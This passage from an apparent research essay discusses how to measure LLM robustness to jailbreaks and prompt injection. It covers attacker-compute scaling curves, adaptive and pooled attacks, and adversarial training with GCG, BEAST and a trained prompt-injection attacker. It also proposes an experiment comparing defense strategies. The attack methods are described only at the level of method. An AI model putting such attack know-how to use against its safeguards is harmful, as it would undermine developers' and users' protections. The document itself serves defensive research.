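These checks push researchers toward attacks tailored to each defense, and defenders can fairly object that the effort may be unequal. If experts spend a month on one defense and an afternoon on another, the first will probably look worse, and the curves will reflect differences in the attackers' effort as well as in the defenses.

The effort behind attacks does vary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen image defenses. For each one, researchers read the paper and source code, guessed at a weakness and rebuilt the attack's objective until it worked. Nobody can say how many attempts or operations that insight was equivalent to. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense and used that defense's own benchmarks, and they warn that their numbers aren't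 necessarily comparable across defenses. They also tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results can refute a claim of near-perfect safety, but they can't show whether circuit breakers have a better or worse exponent than refusal training.

Pooling the attacks makes the comparison fairer. Every attack built against one defense should also run against the others, so that a defense doesn't look weaker merely because it received more attention from attackers. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each example by the attack that does best on it, then averaging. This gives each defense a single score, even when different attacks would rank the defenses differently. If two attacks each break a different half of the requests, the pooled success rate is 100%, not 50%. But an attacker would have to run both attacks to reach 100%, so the compute budget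 has to include both.

Luo and Han's measure accounts for the queries used to try different variants of an attack. Each group of similar attacks gets a fixed number of queries per request, which an attack has to divide among its variants. With 36 queries, an attack that has six variants can try each one six times. Each group's limit stays the same after a defense is added. The limits range from 5 to 80 queries across groups, so the method makes attacks comparable only within a group.

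*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead keeps each attack's published settings, on the grounds that a uniform budget could make an attack work differently from how its inventors intended. It reports the average number of tokens per query alongside the success rate. This tests each attack fairly, but it gives only one point per attack rather than a curve.

Researchers could also use the same amount of compute to tailor an attack to each defense. They could run the same automated search against every defense, with the same attacker model and number of training steps, instead of asking experts to outwit each one. The search might still suit one kind of defense better than another, so it would be sensible to repeat the comparison with a second kind of search.

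Researchers can compare dissimilar attacks by their cost in dollars, as long as they handle failures carefully. When an attack doesn't reach its target, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite, whereas *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower bound. Where none of the tested candidates was a universal jailbreak, it estimates with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200. Reporting a lower bound is more honest than reporting an infinite cost, but the bound applies only to that pool of candidates.

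Another option is to divide the defended model's cost per success by the undefended model's. *TRACE* (2026) defines cost per success as the average budget spent on a request divided by the attack success rate. An attacker who averages 10 attempts per request with an 80% success rate on the undefended model needs 12.5 attempts per success. If the defense raises the average to 40 attempts and lowers the success rate to 20%, the attacker needs 200 attempts per success, and the ratio is 16. The unit cancels, so the same calculation works for attempts, dollars or hours.

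A better intercept can be told apart from a better exponent by taking the ratio of the compute needed to breach each defense at several target success rates, but not at just one. As with the two imaginary defenses at the start, a ratio that stays level as the target rises points to a better intercept, and one that grows points to a better exponent.

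## Adding the defender's budget: testing whether a strategy scales

An attack curve shows how much an attacker gains by using more compute against one finished model. A training strategy scales if increasing the defender's budget for it keeps producing models that are harder to breach. A single curve can't test this, however flat it is, because the defender's budget is the same at every point on it. The test requires attack curves for several models trained with the same strategy on increasingly large budgets, to see how the curve changes as the budget grows.

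Studies that vary the defender's budget often hold the attacker's fixed. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which trains models that use only part of their network for each token, found that training on a quarter to a half of its attack examples usually protected the models about as well as training on the full set. Either the extra examples didn't help, or the test attacks were too weak to show that they did. An attacker-compute scaling curve for each amount of training data could help distinguish these explanations.

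Older evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 classifiers and picked the best one at each level of training compute. Accuracy under attack grew as compute to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute would take a classifier from 60% to only about 61.4%. The researchers used one standard set of attacks throughout, so the result doesn't show how much harder an attacker would have had to work.

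### Attack compute against training compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker's and the defender's budgets. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They turned each model into a binary classifier and fine-tuned it separately for each task.

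The six tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words. An attack succeeds if the model classifies an example correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A seventh task measured refusals of harmful requests, but only on ready-made Qwen models without further adversarial training.

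All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. One tries random tokens, one is GCG, and the third, BEAST, builds its string token by token and keeps the most promising candidates. Adversarial training worked in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples and add the results to a pool.
2. Train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.
3. Save the model, strengthen the attack and repeat.

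With GCG, the training attack grew from 8 steps to 64. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, to keep the total compute similar.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute, because each round used more. After training, attack success still rose smoothly with attack compute, though from a lower level. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the model's pretraining compute succeeded on half of the examples before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded on fewer than 10%.

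Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs per example to reach a 2% success rate, and plotted it against the compute used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attack success rate rises if both sides double their compute. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

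This counts against adversarial training, but less than it seems to, because the defender spends compute on training once, while the attacker spends it again on every input. The estimate is also rather noisy, since the 2% target is only ten of the 500 examples in each test set. And it describes only the examples that are easiest to attack, so the slope could be different at a 50% target.

### What model size changes

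The slopes favor the attacker, but larger models shifted the whole line up and to the left on the plot, which favors the defender. Howe and colleagues argue that this shift matters more in the long run than the slope for any one model. If it continues as models grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

Their argument is reasonable, since developers are making models larger anyway. But it extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and Howe and colleagues point out that more capable models are more attractive targets. When compute is measured in raw operations, part of the shift can also occur because each attack step takes more compute on a larger model. They also plot both budgets as shares of pretraining compute, which removes this effect for Pythia.

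Canale reanalyzed the spam results for eight Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, using a method registered in advance. The analysis estimated how much training compute it takes to hold a 128-step GCG attack to a 10% success rate. That compute grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78. Pretraining compute grows in direct proportion to size in this family, so defense required a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest to 0.03% for the largest.

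That supports the shift, but with a serious reservation, because the smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have inflated their compute figures. Among the four smallest models, which all trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from -0.37 to 0.87.

Canale's reanalysis also shows how much depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Training against random tokens, a weaker attack than GCG, did not reduce GCG's success rate to the 10% target at any model size or amount of compute tested. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

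Even training on GCG protected models less well when the attack changed. Protection carried over to BEAST, the weaker attack. But when Howe and colleagues moved the GCG string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. New attacks also made the slopes worse for the defender.

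Classification was a sensible choice because even tiny models can do it and attacks can be scored without a judge. But an attacker only has to flip one label, so there is no long harmful answer for circuit breakers to interrupt. Howe and colleagues' results cover only data-coverage training. They suggest testing circuit breakers and latent-space attacks in future work, and say that generating training attacks in latent space might change the slopes in the defender's favor.

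### Data coverage at a very large budget

OpenAI has since tried data coverage on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a message, web page or email to make a model disobey its developer or user. It trained this attacker and a varied set of defenders against each other, so that progress on one side produced harder examples for the other. The run took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used the attacks in training GPT-5.6.

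A smaller controlled experiment is more informative about scaling. Defenders became steadily more robust to held-out attacks during training, and they improved faster and further when trained against an attacker that was also learning than against a fixed one. A larger budget for data coverage therefore seems to improve robustness more if it also improves the attacks.

Across OpenAI's released models, GPT-Red's success rate in one held-out exercise fell with each generation, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. The models differ in many ways besides the defender's budget, so this decline doesn't isolate the budget's effect. The test may also overstate the newest model's robustness, because GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. On attacks and domains kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Wallace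 and colleagues also trained GPT-Red less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, so the results may not carry over to harmful requests.

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) gives a reason why coverage might stop scaling. In its model, a defender spreads a fixed budget c evenly over the S ways an attacker can combine skills. Each combination gets c/S, so the attacker gains as S grows. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so covering the triples as thoroughly as the pairs would take about 33 times the budget.

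The calculation is accurate only if training on one combination does little to protect against the others. Training on Ackerman and Panickssery's few thousand many-shot examples also protected against attacks from two sources outside the training data, so actual coverage may exceed c/S.

### Spending compute on each answer

A developer can also use compute after training, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* measured attack success for two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning. This gives an attacker scaling curve for each amount of reasoning, though the defender's compute goes to reasoning instead of training.

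On tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic with a planted instruction to give a wrong answer, more reasoning often pushed the attack success rate toward zero, even though the models had received no adversarial training for these tasks. On harmful requests, extra reasoning didn't reliably help, because attackers kept finding phrasings that the rules didn't clearly forbid, and longer reasoning can't make a vague rule precise.

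*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that compute spent on answers helps most if training has already made the model robust. The paper tests three models that read images, each with a different amount of adversarial training. The attack changed an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The defense was a sentence in the prompt that stated the truth and told the model to trust the text over the image. Repeating the sentence used more compute. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed.

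| Adversarial training | No sentence | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The sentence helped the heavily trained model far more than the others. When the attacker could change each pixel only a quarter as much, the lightly trained model benefited too, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2.

But most of the heavily trained model's gain came from the first copy. If the two averages are independent, the further increase from 50.8 to 63.2 is no larger than its standard error, so the table is better evidence that the instruction helps than that more compute does. A second experiment used step-by-step reasoning on 200 attacked images. Accuracy rose by 9.5 and 11 percentage points for the two adversarially trained models, and by 6.5 points for the untrained one. McDonald and colleagues count only the first two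 gains as statistically significant, but with 200 images the gap between 6.5 and 9.5 could easily be due to chance.

If the hypothesis is right, the defender's two budgets interact. A training strategy could look mediocre when the model answers immediately and much better when it has time to reason. Researchers comparing two strategies should therefore give both models the same reasoning budget, and preferably repeat the comparison at more than one budget.

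### Two invented strategies

Suppose a developer tries two training strategies on the same model and doubles the budget twice. Strategy A raises the intercept a from 5 to 10 to 20 and leaves the exponent b at 0.3. Strategy B leaves a at 5 and lowers b from 0.30 to 0.25 to 0.20. The cost-to-breach formula gives the number of attempts per request that an attacker needs for three target success rates:

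| Defense budget | A, 10% | B, 10% | A, 50% | B, 50% | A, 95% | B, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 725 | 725 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
| 2 | 134 | 22 | 7,300 | 2,700 | 43 million | 90 million |
| 4 | 1,350 | 48 | 74,000 | 19,500 | 430 million | 8.8 billion |

At the largest defense budget, an attacker needs about four times as many attempts against A as against B to reach a 50% success rate, but about 20 times as many against B as against A to reach 95%. The curves cross at about a million attempts, where both success rates are 73%. If a study stopped at 10,000 attempts, the success rate would be 28% against A and 45% against B, and there would be no direct evidence that B ever does better.

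How the numbers change from row to row matters more for scaling than the last row does. For A, each doubling of the defender's budget multiplies the compute an attacker needs by about 10. For B at the 50% target, the first doubling multiplies it by 3.7 and the second by 7.2. If b kept falling by 0.05 per doubling, the next two doublings would multiply the required compute by 27 and 725, and B would be far ahead of A after the second. But b can't keep falling at that rate, because it would reach zero after four more doublings. If it stopped at 0.20, B would never catch up with A at the 50% target. Three budgets aren't enough to tell which of these will happen.

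Strategy A also shows that a strategy can scale without changing the exponent at all. Suppose a grows with the defense budget D as D^g while b stays fixed. The cost to breach is proportional to a^(1/b), so

cost to breach ∝ D^(g/b)

In the kind of plot that Howe and colleagues drew, g/b is the slope, and it is above 1 when g is larger than b. With b at 0.3, the compute an attacker needs doubles with each doubling of the defender's budget if a rises by 23% each time. In the example, a doubles whenever the budget doubles, so g is 1 and the slope is 3.3. Finding that a strategy "only moves the intercept" therefore doesn't settle whether it scales, because that depends on how fast the intercept moves as the defender's budget grows.

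### A fair comparison

None of the studies above compares data-coverage training with mechanism-targeting training while varying both the attacker's and the defender's budgets. An experiment that did so would start from one base model and give both strategies the same harmful texts, so that better data couldn't explain a better result. The data-coverage version would learn to refuse the requests behind those texts, and the mechanism-targeting version would use them to find the representations to disrupt. Training should also leave out the same few categories of harm for both strategies, to test whether protection extends beyond the training examples.

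Training cost has to include the search for attacks, as it does in Howe and colleagues' calculations. This matters a lot for adversarial training and very little for circuit breakers, which train in minutes. If extra training steps stop helping a strategy, its developers should be free to spend the money on broader data instead. A fair comparison uses the best model each strategy can produce at each budget, much as Debenedetti and colleagues compared only their best classifiers.

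The models also have to remain equally useful, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack curve. Canale proposes fixing a maximum refusal rate on harmless requests and a maximum loss of capability before the experiment starts. For accuracy, Canale used a limit of two percentage points. That limit would have ruled out Sheshadri and colleagues' version of Llama 3 with latent perturbations, because its general-knowledge score fell by 2.6 points. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) sets a good example by reporting safety, refusals of harmless requests and general reasoning side by side for training sets of 100 to 80,000 examples.

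The test needs at least three defense budgets, and four or five would be much better. Canale gives a formula for the precision of a slope measured at evenly spaced model sizes, and it also applies to budgets. Let σ be the typical scatter of the logarithm of the compute needed for a breach around the fitted line. If the budgets span a factor of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is ±3.9σ with three budgets, ±1.25σ with four and ±0.87σ with five. Several training runs at each budget would narrow the interval further and show how much two models trained in the same way differ.

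Ehghaghi and colleagues found that training that protects a model against one attack can weaken it against another, so testing with only one attack would be risky. The attacks should include repeated sampling, an optimization attack, many-shot prompts and an attacker model that learns from each refusal. In Wallace and colleagues' tests, an attacker that could revise its attempts succeeded more often than one making the same number of independent attempts. At least one attack should not have been used in training either model, and each defense should also face adaptive attacks.

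For repeated sampling, the researchers should record every success and failure to estimate p for each request as well as the average curve. Biroli names the small number of requests, 400 in that study, as the main limit on fits at large budgets. By the rule of thumb for Beta-binomial fits, 500 requests would give a standard error of about 0.015 for an exponent near 0.3. The researchers would then easily detect a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 but could miss one from 0.30 to 0.25.

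A well-funded group could afford this experiment. Two strategies, four budgets and three training runs make 24 models, or 25 with the original. If the attacker makes 50 attempts at every request and 1,000 attempts at a random 100 of them, each model produces 120,000 answers. The total is 3 million, less than twice the 1.59 million attempts that Hughes and colleagues allowed for a single model.

For models that attackers can't breach within the budget, the analysis should use a lower bound on the compute needed to breach them, since dropping those models would bias the result against the best defenses. The researchers should also state in advance what difference would count as a win, and call the result undetermined if the confidence interval is too wide to tell.

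### Which results would favor which strategy

Mechanism-targeting training would succeed most clearly if the exponent kept falling as the defense budget grew, under every attack and on the held-out harms too. The per-request estimates should then show the hardest requests becoming disproportionately harder. A curve that flattened only because some requests had become impossible wouldn't count as a success.

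Data-coverage training could be the better strategy without flattening the attacker-compute scaling curve if the compute needed to breach it grew faster than the defender's budget, including under unfamiliar attacks, while the other strategy stopped improving after a small budget. That limit is quite possible, since circuit breakers take little compute to train and nobody has shown that a hundred times as much would make them much better. If data-coverage training also lowered the exponent as its examples became more varied, the original hypothesis would be wrong about how each strategy affects the curve.

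It seems at least as likely that one strategy would be ahead at low targets and the other at high ones, as in the invented example. A higher intercept would then help more against attackers who want any harmful answer at all, while a lower exponent would help more against those who need answers to nearly every request.

Both strategies may also fail to scale on a fixed model. If the attacker's cost grew more slowly than the defender's under the best attack for each model, as it did for Howe and colleagues' classifiers, a larger training budget would still improve safety, but by less for each additional dollar. The next experiment would then repeat the comparison on larger base models to test whether size changes how the two costs compare for chatbots, as it did for the classifiers.
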